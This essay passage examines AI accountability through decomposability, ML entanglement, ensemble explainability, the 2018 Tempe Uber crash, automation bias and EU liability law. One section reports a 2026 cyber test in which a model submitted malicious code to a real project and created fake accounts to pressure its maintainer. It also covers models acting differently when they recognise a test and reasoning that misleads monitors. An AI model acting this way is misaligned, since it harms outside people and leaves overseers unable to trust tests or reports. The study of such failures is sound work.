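### Simon's conditions for understanding parts separately

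Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, supplied the theory behind this kind of design in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles.

Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. If both differences start at 20 degrees, after an hour the cubicles differ by only 0.3 degrees and the rooms still differ by more than 18. An engineer can then predict the heat flow between the rooms using just the average temperature of each room. Simon claims that, in general, each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the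 long run the other parts affect it only through a summary like this average.

An engineer can ignore the inside of a component only if the component interacts weakly with the rest of the system and the summary that passes between them keeps the same meaning. For example, if a contractor replaces one room's Celsius thermometer with a Fahrenheit one, an engineer who still reads it as Celsius will make wrong predictions even though the building hasn't changed.

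Accountants meet both conditions fairly well. Their private thoughts affect a bank mainly through what they write in its books, and double-entry bookkeeping has kept roughly the same form since the fifteenth century. This helps to explain why auditors can check a bank's books without studying its accountants' brains. The comparison extends to a neural network only if the network meets the same conditions.

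### Entanglement in machine learning

In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that changing one part of a machine-learning system often affects the rest, a problem their paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a bank removes one feature and retrains its risk-scoring network, the network may weigh all the other features differently. The problem can also spread through what they called undeclared consumers. For example, a marketing team might start using the risk scores to decide who gets a credit card offer without telling the engineers, who could then unknowingly disrupt the campaign when they improve the scores.

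In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Ruihan Wu and colleagues showed that improving one model can make a whole system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that depend on it. They found this in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. It's easier to see how this can happen in a simpler case, where a car must brake for people but not for objects and meets these four things equally often.

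| What is there | Old model's label | New model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Adult |
| Child | Adult | Post |
| Post | Post | Post |
| Bin | Post | Bin |

The old model is right only half the time, but the car always brakes correctly because the model never confuses people with objects. The new model is right three-quarters of the time, but it gives children and posts the same label. Retraining the braking program can't recover the difference, so the car must either hit children or brake for posts. The new labels break the rule Simas proved for summaries because they merge two states that require different decisions.

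Interfaces can also change without warning, especially when a company rents its model from a supplier. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tracked how OpenAI's GPT-4 answered a set of programming problems. Between March and June 2023, the share of its answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put extra formatting marks around the code. A product that passed the answers straight to another program could have stopped working even if the code itself had improved.

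Training can also link behaviours that seem unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. An engineer testing only the programming stage would not have looked for these answers.

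Engineers can restore some of the separation by keeping a fixed version of the model, rejecting outputs in the wrong format, and retesting the whole chain after every change. Testing each stage against its own criterion isn't enough, because the new model in the braking example would pass an accuracy test by a wider margin than the old one.

### When simple models vote

Simple models can become hard to explain when they are combined, even if they are combined by a vote. Random forests and boosted trees, two widely used methods, are ensembles, meaning groups of models that vote on each case. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows how the type, size and number of models in an ensemble affect how much computation it takes to explain the result.

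Suppose the bank uses two points formulas and lends only if both approve. The lending formula requires at least 100 points. The fraud formula awards the same points but rejects any total above 100 as suspiciously high. Five yes-or-no features are worth 12, 23, 31, 44 and 58 points. Each formula is easy to explain alone. Together they approve only applicants with exactly 100 points, but it takes some work to discover that no applicant can score 100. The nearest possible totals are 98 (23 + 31 + 44) and 101 (12 + 31 + 58).

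Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use this problem to prove that an ensemble of just two points formulas can be intractable to explain. But the problem is hard only when the numbers are very long. With 100 features and no total above 10,000, a computer can add the features one at a time and keep a list of the totals it can reach. This takes about a million steps, so the result would matter little to a bank with ordinary points formulas.

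With decision trees, by contrast, every applicant ends up at one leaf, or endpoint, of each tree. A computer can therefore analyse the vote by going through the possible combinations of leaves. Three trees with 133 leaves each have about 2.4 million combinations. A hundred trees with four leaves each have almost the same total number of leaves, but 4¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

Bassan and colleagues prove that most of the explanations they study take polynomial time to compute when the number of trees is fixed. The exception is the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find even for a single tree. If the number of trees can grow, explanation becomes intractable even when every tree is tiny. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. Combining neural networks by voting does not add the same difficulty, because engineers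 can merge several networks into one larger network, and a single network is already hard to explain.

The bank can record how each tree voted on each application and show that it counted the votes correctly. That might satisfy an auditor, but a list of a hundred votes doesn't tell the refused applicant which facts decided her case.

### Accidents among simple parts

Interactions do more harm when they happen faster than people can respond. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and are tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next.

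At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought this meant the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers understood both the valve and the indicator well, but the operators misinterpreted the summary that passed from one to the other.

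Kroll cites aviation as evidence that complex systems can still have strong safety guarantees. Aircraft engineers start from invariants, which are properties that must always hold, such as a control moving the matching surface on the wing. They then fit several actuators so that one failure can't violate the invariant. Airline accidents are very rare, which counts against Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable".

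Boeing neglected this kind of protection in the 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software was far simpler than a neural network, but it acted on readings from one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more predictably, which fits Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause accidents. The simple steps around a learned component can also cause them, since each step is one more part that can interact with the rest. Slowing a system down often helps. If a loan officer has a day to review the network's decisions before any money moves, a strange interaction between two rules will probably cause only an awkward phone call. The same fault in a system that pays out within seconds could empty an account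 before anyone noticed.

### How a model differs from an accountant

Auditing even a well-isolated model differs from auditing an employee, because people share a psychology that helps them judge each other. According to DataIQ, Bryson accepts that a court can form a view of whether a human witness is lying but can't do this with an AI system. She thinks the code, logs and outcomes can make up for this. The loss is smaller than it seems, because people are poor at detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments in 2006 and found that people judged correctly only 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

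A shared psychology is more useful for predicting what someone will do in a new situation. A manager who has watched an accountant handle petty cash honestly for ten years has some basis for trusting her with the payroll. When a model answers questions well, it is less clear how it will behave in other tasks, as the experiment with insecure code suggests.

Sanctions also affect accountants and AI models differently. If an auditor checks a random 5% of entries, an accountant who plans to make 20 false ones has a 64% chance of getting caught. She could lose her career or go to prison, so the audit probably prevents many frauds that it would not have detected. A model has no career to lose and, as Bryson argues, no reliable dread of punishment. Audits of AI therefore have to deter the people who build and use it, and auditors may need to check more of a model's work than they would an accountant's.

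Companies can also copy a model any number of times. Suppose a bank has 500 loan officers and each has a 2% chance of holding some hidden prejudice. About ten of them will hold it, and they will treat perhaps one in fifty of the bank's applicants unfairly. If one network replaces all the officers and has a 2% chance of the same bias, the average harm is the same, but there is now a 2% chance that every applicant is treated unfairly. Copying also has advantages, because testers can run the same network a million times, which they could not do with a loan officer, and a single correction reaches every branch at once.

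### Models that behave differently under test

All these comparisons rely on tests showing how the model will behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found reasons to doubt this. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

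Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation, giving the model more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often as before when allowed to resume the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

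People also do things they know to be wrong, so this gap alone doesn't make models unlike staff. But it does mean that an auditor can't rely on interviewing a model. Its written reasoning has a similar weakness because, like Wirecard's paperwork, it comes from the party under examination. Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead the programs that monitor models for misconduct.

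The newest Anthropic model in the experiment, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it showed more awareness that it might be in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of this awareness or because of better training. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, found signs in about 29% of transcripts that it suspected a test but didn't write this down. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that these signs were most common in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting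 shutdown.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% of them. Running a million more tests would measure that 0.2% more precisely, but wouldn't reveal the 2% rate in real tasks. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training that rewards good conduct in tests could produce the same pattern.

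The problem does not require a complex component either. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with ordinary software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions during the test. American regulators announced in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the first clues by measuring exhaust during normal driving. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work. They can also monitor a model in real use, though a rare and irreversible failure might do its damage before monitoring revealed a pattern.

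### Treating a model as an insider risk

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed in October 2026 that companies treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). Under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The proposal accepts Bryson's comparison with staff but assumes the employee might do harm, so it doesn't depend on the model passing its tests honestly.

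Banks have long used such precautions. They limit what each employee can access, require two signatures on large payments, and often make staff take two weeks' leave in a row, because many frauds are discovered when the fraudster isn't there to hide them. None of this requires anyone to understand the employee's mind. Being able to interrupt a task also loosens the coupling that worried Perrow, provided someone notices the problem in time.

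The two-signature rule works less well if copies of one model provide both signatures, because the second copy may accept the first copy's bad reasoning. If it always does, the second signature catches no mistakes. A bank that wants independent review needs a person, a simple rule or a sufficiently different model.

### Which kinds of complexity matter

The size of a component is a weaker objection to Bryson's argument than people often assume. If a simple program checks the important outputs of a translation network with billions of parameters, a company can answer for that network more easily than for a short piece of flight software that relies on a single sensor. Size remains an obstacle for people who need an explanation and have no other way to check the result, as is often the case for someone refused a loan.

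Interaction between components is harder to deal with, because testing one part may no longer predict its effect on the whole. InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026) reports Bryson's view that the law should favour the simplest kind of AI that does the job. The results on ensembles suggest that lawmakers shouldn't measure simplicity by the size of the parts, since a hundred tiny decision trees can be much harder to explain than three large ones.

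Models that behave differently when tested pose the most serious difficulty, because this makes the evidence behind the comparison with accountants unreliable. The company can still answer for its choice to use such a model. But InfoQ also reports a stricter rule of Bryson's, that developers shouldn't deliver a product if they can't tell whether its outputs are acceptable. Applied consistently, that rule would keep a model with unreliable test results out of any job where nobody could catch its mistakes in time or undo them.

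## Tracing fault through records instead of explaining the model

A company that cannot explain its model may still be able to show how people built, tested and used it. Bryson considers a system transparent enough for accountability if, when something goes wrong, we can tell who is at fault. If someone intended the harm, we should be able to tell whether it was the funder, the developing organisation, one of its developers, a hacker, an operator or the organisation that ran the system; if the cause was negligence, whether it occurred in development or in operation.

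Suppose the bank's network wrongly refuses hundreds of applicants because it treats a blank income field as an income of zero. An engineer with a grudge may have caused this deliberately, the developers may never have tested blank fields, or branch staff may have ignored an instruction to fill them in. The network's behaviour has the same explanation in each case, so the bank can't use that explanation to decide whether to call the police, change its testing or retrain branch staff.

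### The argument and its premises

Bryson's argument, pieced together from several works, has three premises:

- Transparency is useful because it helps people correct their practices and deters them from misconduct.
- Correction and deterrence both require knowing who decided what.
- These decisions are far fewer than a model's parameters, and developers can record them.

If all three are true, investigators can get what they need without a full explanation of the model.

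The first premise applies to much of what regulators and courts do. InfoQ reports that Bryson sees accountability as the goal and transparency as only a means to it. She also recognises other uses of transparency, such as helping developers debug a system. A bank that learns nobody tested blank fields can add the test. But if its network refuses good applicants for a reason nobody can find, knowing who approved the network won't repair it, although the bank can still withdraw it.

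The second premise does not always hold, because some harm happens when nobody makes a decision. For example, three teams may each have assumed that another would test the blank fields. This shows up in the records only if someone was responsible for approving the tests and that approval is missing. Bryson suggests that the law could treat a lack of measures to promote accountability as negligence, and needless obfuscation as deliberate evasion.

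The third premise is the strongest. In her 2020 chapter on AI and the law, Bryson lists the main choices in machine learning: the algorithm, the training data, when the model is ready for release, how tests establish this, and whether testing continues after release. If ten people each record five choices a week for a year, an auditor has 2,600 entries to read, compared with a million parameters in the bank's network. But it is hard to know what to record, because a choice that later proves fatal may have looked trivial when it was made.

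### What to record, and how records fail

A process audit relies on these records. In Bryson's examples, reported by InfoQ, auditors ask whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran, and how it knew the product was ready for release. The table lists seven kinds of record that would help an auditor or an accident investigator.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | How it can fail |
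|---|---|---|
| System design | What should the system do, and which risks did the designers accept? | Engineers change the system but not the document |
| Origin of data and code | Where did each part come from, and who approved it? | A supplier hides its sources, or someone slips false examples into the data |
| Signed change history | Who changed what, and when? | Staff share a password, or approve changes without reading them |
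| Training settings | Which data, objective and stopping point produced this model? | An engineer adjusts a run by hand and doesn't note it |
| Test results | What did the developers know about its faults? | They keep only the best results, or tested an earlier version |
| Release decision | Who judged it ready, on what evidence and over whose objections? | The form has a signature but no reasons |
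| Operating logs | What did the system detect and do, and who was in charge? | A sensor or clock is wrong, or the company deletes logs after a month |

Records can go out of date without any bad intent. Bryson points out that whenever people keep the same information in two places, someone will eventually update one and forget the other. Programmers usually update the code, because the product depends on it, and leave the documentation describing an earlier version of the system.

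Technical safeguards can make falsification harder. In a common design for change histories, each entry includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one, so a regulator who kept a copy of last month's final fingerprint could detect the alteration. This design doesn't stop an engineer from making a false entry. If entries are digitally signed, the signature identifies the key that was used but not the person who used it.

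People can also destroy records. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 over its emissions software, it admitted that employees had deleted documents to obstruct the investigation. A missing record may suggest guilt, but it doesn't show who did what.

Operating logs can be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. When its Horizon accounting system showed money missing, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, and it used the system's own output as proof against people who said the system was wrong. In 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have created false shortfalls. Investigators need independent records to compare, and they had many after a fatal crash in Arizona.

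### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

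The car's logs gave this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detected her, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that it would drive along the next lane |
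| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between those two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
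| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The system detected Herzberg in plenty of time but repeatedly lost track of where she was going. Whenever its classification of an object changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so someone who had been walking steadily across the road looked like something that had just appeared. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only from the movements of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

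The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had set a maximum of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), well below what the car could do. It had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. If the maximum allowed braking still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the system would slow the car gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

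A rough calculation shows how much these settings mattered. The car covered about 22 metres in its last 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to less than 20 mph. But Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. Under that limit, the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph even without the pause. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph. People chose these settings and could write them down without knowing how the software classified objects.

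### Uber's decisions before the crash

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

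Uber had also cut the staff in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, which let it put more cars on the road. Before then, one employee watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Afterward, one person did both jobs, using a simpler tablet. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. It couldn't tell the NTSB how often it had checked, because it kept a record only when it found a violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

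Other documents showed that Uber had anticipated the danger. Its cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing away from crosswalks, a possibility that another part of the company had left out of the software. The division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. An auditor could have discovered all this before the crash, but Arizona didn't require Uber to apply for permission to test with an operator on board.

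### Comparing the records

NTSB investigators needed several independent sources to establish what Vasquez had been doing. She told them that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her bag. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it. The cabin video showed her placing a phone low in the centre console before the trip, and a streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

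The dashboard video, by contrast, was misleading. Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that no driver could have reacted in time. But when police recreated the scene at night, an officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time to prevent the crash.

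These records didn't settle what Vasquez was looking at, because it was out of the camera's view. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, she was still distracted, but partly by work. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested that account.

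### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's account is excellent evidence about what happened, but the board doesn't assign fault or decide who should pay or go to prison. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

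In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. The prosecutor's office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The decision left open charges against Uber's managers or employees, and the company had settled with Herzberg's family (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

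Her lawyer told the court that, with only one employee in the car, such a crash was bound to happen. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The records support both statements but don't determine how to divide the blame, which fell mostly on the person nearest to the accident.

The investigation largely met Bryson's criterion. The records show failures in both development and operation, but no sign that anyone intended harm. However, the NTSB mostly attributes the important choices to Uber's self-driving division as a whole, not to named managers. Such findings are enough to hold a company liable but not to prosecute the manager who removed the second operator.

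### What the investigation did not need to explain

The NTSB established why the car didn't brake without establishing why the software misclassified Herzberg. Its report gives inconsistent explanations for the misclassification. One passage says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. Another says the system could identify pedestrians in such places but didn't predict that they would cross, and attributes the misclassification to the difficulty of identifying objects. Investigators would have had to study the classifier itself to choose between these accounts.

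Uber could still correct most of what went wrong. It changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause, left Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

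This works because classifiers will always make some mistakes, and engineers can design the rest of the car to tolerate them. The bank has no such safeguard for a refused applicant who would have repaid. The Tempe crash was also unusually easy to investigate because investigators knew at once that something had gone wrong, and where and when. A bank that wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty may have no reason to check its logs, even if they are perfect.

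### Does accountability make people more careful?

Deterrence works only if people who expect to answer for their mistakes make fewer of them. Watching a machine that rarely fails is a hard test of whether they do. In one experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students performed simulated flying tasks involving 100 events, some with an automated aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without one. When the aid gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew their other instruments were always right.

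The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84. An aid can therefore improve results while making people worse at catching its failures. Uber had hired Vasquez to catch the failures of its self-driving system, on a route she had already completed 73 times in self-driving mode.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss events or follow wrong instructions. This supports Bryson's argument, but the students did short tasks in a laboratory and knew exactly what they would have to justify.

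The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on pilots, as a regulator would, had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but that may mean either that a sense of responsibility makes pilots careful or only that careful pilots tend to feel responsible.

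A second person may also help less than the NTSB assumed. In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. A second Uber employee might still have made a difference, because few people would watch television at work with a colleague beside them.

Research on modern AI advice is also mixed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that raising the stakes could make people better or worse at judging when to rely on AI advice, depending on the conditions. Explaining the advice sometimes reduced the harm from pressure. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but people may decide worse when they try to anticipate what someone else will want. Liel and Zalmanson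 (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people follow algorithms partly because their workplace treats the algorithms as legitimate.

These findings suggest how accountability could backfire. If a borrower defaults, a loan officer who overrode the bank's network has to defend the decision alone, while one who followed it can blame the network. The more an officer fears having to justify herself, the more reason she has to agree with the network. The bank could reduce this problem by reviewing mistaken overrides and mistaken agreement equally, and by asking how she reached her decision, whatever the outcome.

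Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If supervisors had watched the video from one randomly chosen trip in 20, they would have had a 98% chance of catching an operator who used a phone on 73 trips. Uber already had the cameras and a severe penalty, but an operator who knew that supervisors rarely watched the video had little to fear. Even frequent checks can't make people good at a task that exceeds their attention span. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people work with automation.

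### Contesting a decision instead of finding fault

The refused loan applicant wants the bank to correct the false entry and reconsider, and she may not care who was at fault. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) tentatively proposes contestability as an alternative when nobody can explain a system's inner workings. People can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

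Walmsley distinguishes between outward transparency, such as honesty about a system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and functional transparency about how it works inside. Companies can achieve outward transparency by being honest, but functional transparency may be impossible. Having a person review decisions is one way to make them contestable without it. A judge, for example, could treat a COMPAS risk score as one piece of evidence, alongside the defendant's objections. Walmsley also suggests that engineers build contestability into how they train a system.

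Bryson's records help a regulator find out what an organisation did wrong, often after the harm is irreversible. Contestability lets a person appeal a decision, which can help them quickly even if everyone involved acted reasonably, but only if somebody can still change the decision. Herzberg had no chance to contest the car's prediction that she was a bicycle staying in the next lane.

Walmsley acknowledges that human review takes time and that reviewers can add their own biases. The experiments on automation suggest that a reviewer who sees the network's score may also simply agree with it, so the bank could have reviewers reach a view before they see the score. The scope of an appeal matters too. In 2020, English pupils couldn't challenge Ofqual's model itself.

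Unfair discrimination is especially hard to contest one case at a time. Walmsley notes that researchers can detect bias against a group statistically, but a company can usually find a plausible reason for any single decision. An applicant who can easily show that a missed payment isn't hers still can't show from one refusal that the network is biased against recent immigrants.

Appeals and records are more useful together. The applicant needs the bank's record of her data to discover the false entry, and the bank can use appeals to find faults in its system. If 40 of its last 50 successful appeals came from people who had left the income field blank, the system probably has a fault. Engineers can confirm this by filling in the blanks and running the network again.

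## How liability law deals with systems nobody can explain

Even good records may not show what happened inside a model. A court must still award compensation or refuse it, so the law needs rules about who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Fault, defects and the burden of proof

Suppose a patient with diabetes uses a phone app that recommends insulin doses. A neural network calculates each dose from her blood sugar readings and what she enters about her meal. One evening it recommends 14 units instead of her usual 6. She takes that dose, her blood sugar falls dangerously low, and she faints and breaks her wrist.

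Under fault liability, she has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her injury. She might show, for example, that it never tested the app on people of her weight. Under strict product liability, she has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but she can win even if the company took every reasonable precaution.

The person making a claim normally bears the burden of proof, and so loses if the court can't tell what happened. If experts can't say whether the dose came from a flaw in the network or a mistyped meal entry, the patient gets nothing. Opacity then protects the company even under strict liability, because a defect in a neural network can be as hard to prove as carelessness.

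Courts also differ in how sure they have to be. In a civil case, an English judge asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, while a German judge generally has to be convinced that it is true, with no serious doubt left. A patient whose experts put the chance of a defect at 80% could win in England but lose in Germany.

### The Product Liability Directive

European countries have had strict product liability since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles this by counting software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the directive covers software however the supplier delivers it, so cloud services and AI systems are included. Free and open-source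 software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong answer from a dosing app doesn't necessarily prove a defect, since nobody can expect the app to be perfect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses and whether it can keep learning after release. A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product's release. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

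The Directive deals with opacity in two ways. First, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, rather than as unlabelled parameters.

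Second, the court must sometimes presume what the claimant can't prove:

| What has happened in the case | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
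| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for neural networks, but how much it helps claimants depends on the country. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in systems like England's, where that is already enough to win. It could help much more in Germany, where courts usually require greater certainty.

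European judges had already started to relax the rules of proof. In 2015, according to Mondaq, the EU Court of Justice ruled that if a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators failed much more often than normal, a court could treat every device in the group as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017, the Court allowed national judges to use serious, specific and consistent evidence to infer that a vaccine was defective and had caused an illness, even without a scientific consensus.

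### One claim from injury to judgment

Suppose the patient lives in Germany, bought the app in 2027 and fainted in April 2028, a week after an update. She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. She sues the manufacturer. If it were based outside the EU, she could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the defect were in a neural network that another company had supplied, she could claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

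She first presents her dose history, her sensor readings and the hospital's report. These make her claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to disclose its tests of the update and the complaints it has received. Ten of the app's 100,000 users report a dangerously high recommendation in an ordinary fortnight, but 50 did in the fortnight after the update. If nothing else changed, the update accounts for about 40 of those 50 reports, so there is roughly an 80% chance that it caused hers.

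The experts on both sides study the network and can't explain why it chose 14 units. The judge decides that the network's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and that the complaints make both a defect and a causal link likely. She therefore presumes both.

The manufacturer now has to rebut the presumptions. It suggests that the patient entered her meal wrongly, but its own log shows that she entered it correctly. Its terms of use exclude all liability for injuries, but the Directive makes such terms ineffective against an injured person. The manufacturer would avoid liability if it proved that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that matters most for harms no one could foresee. That defence fails here because the manufacturer could have found the problem by running the new version on old readings before releasing it.

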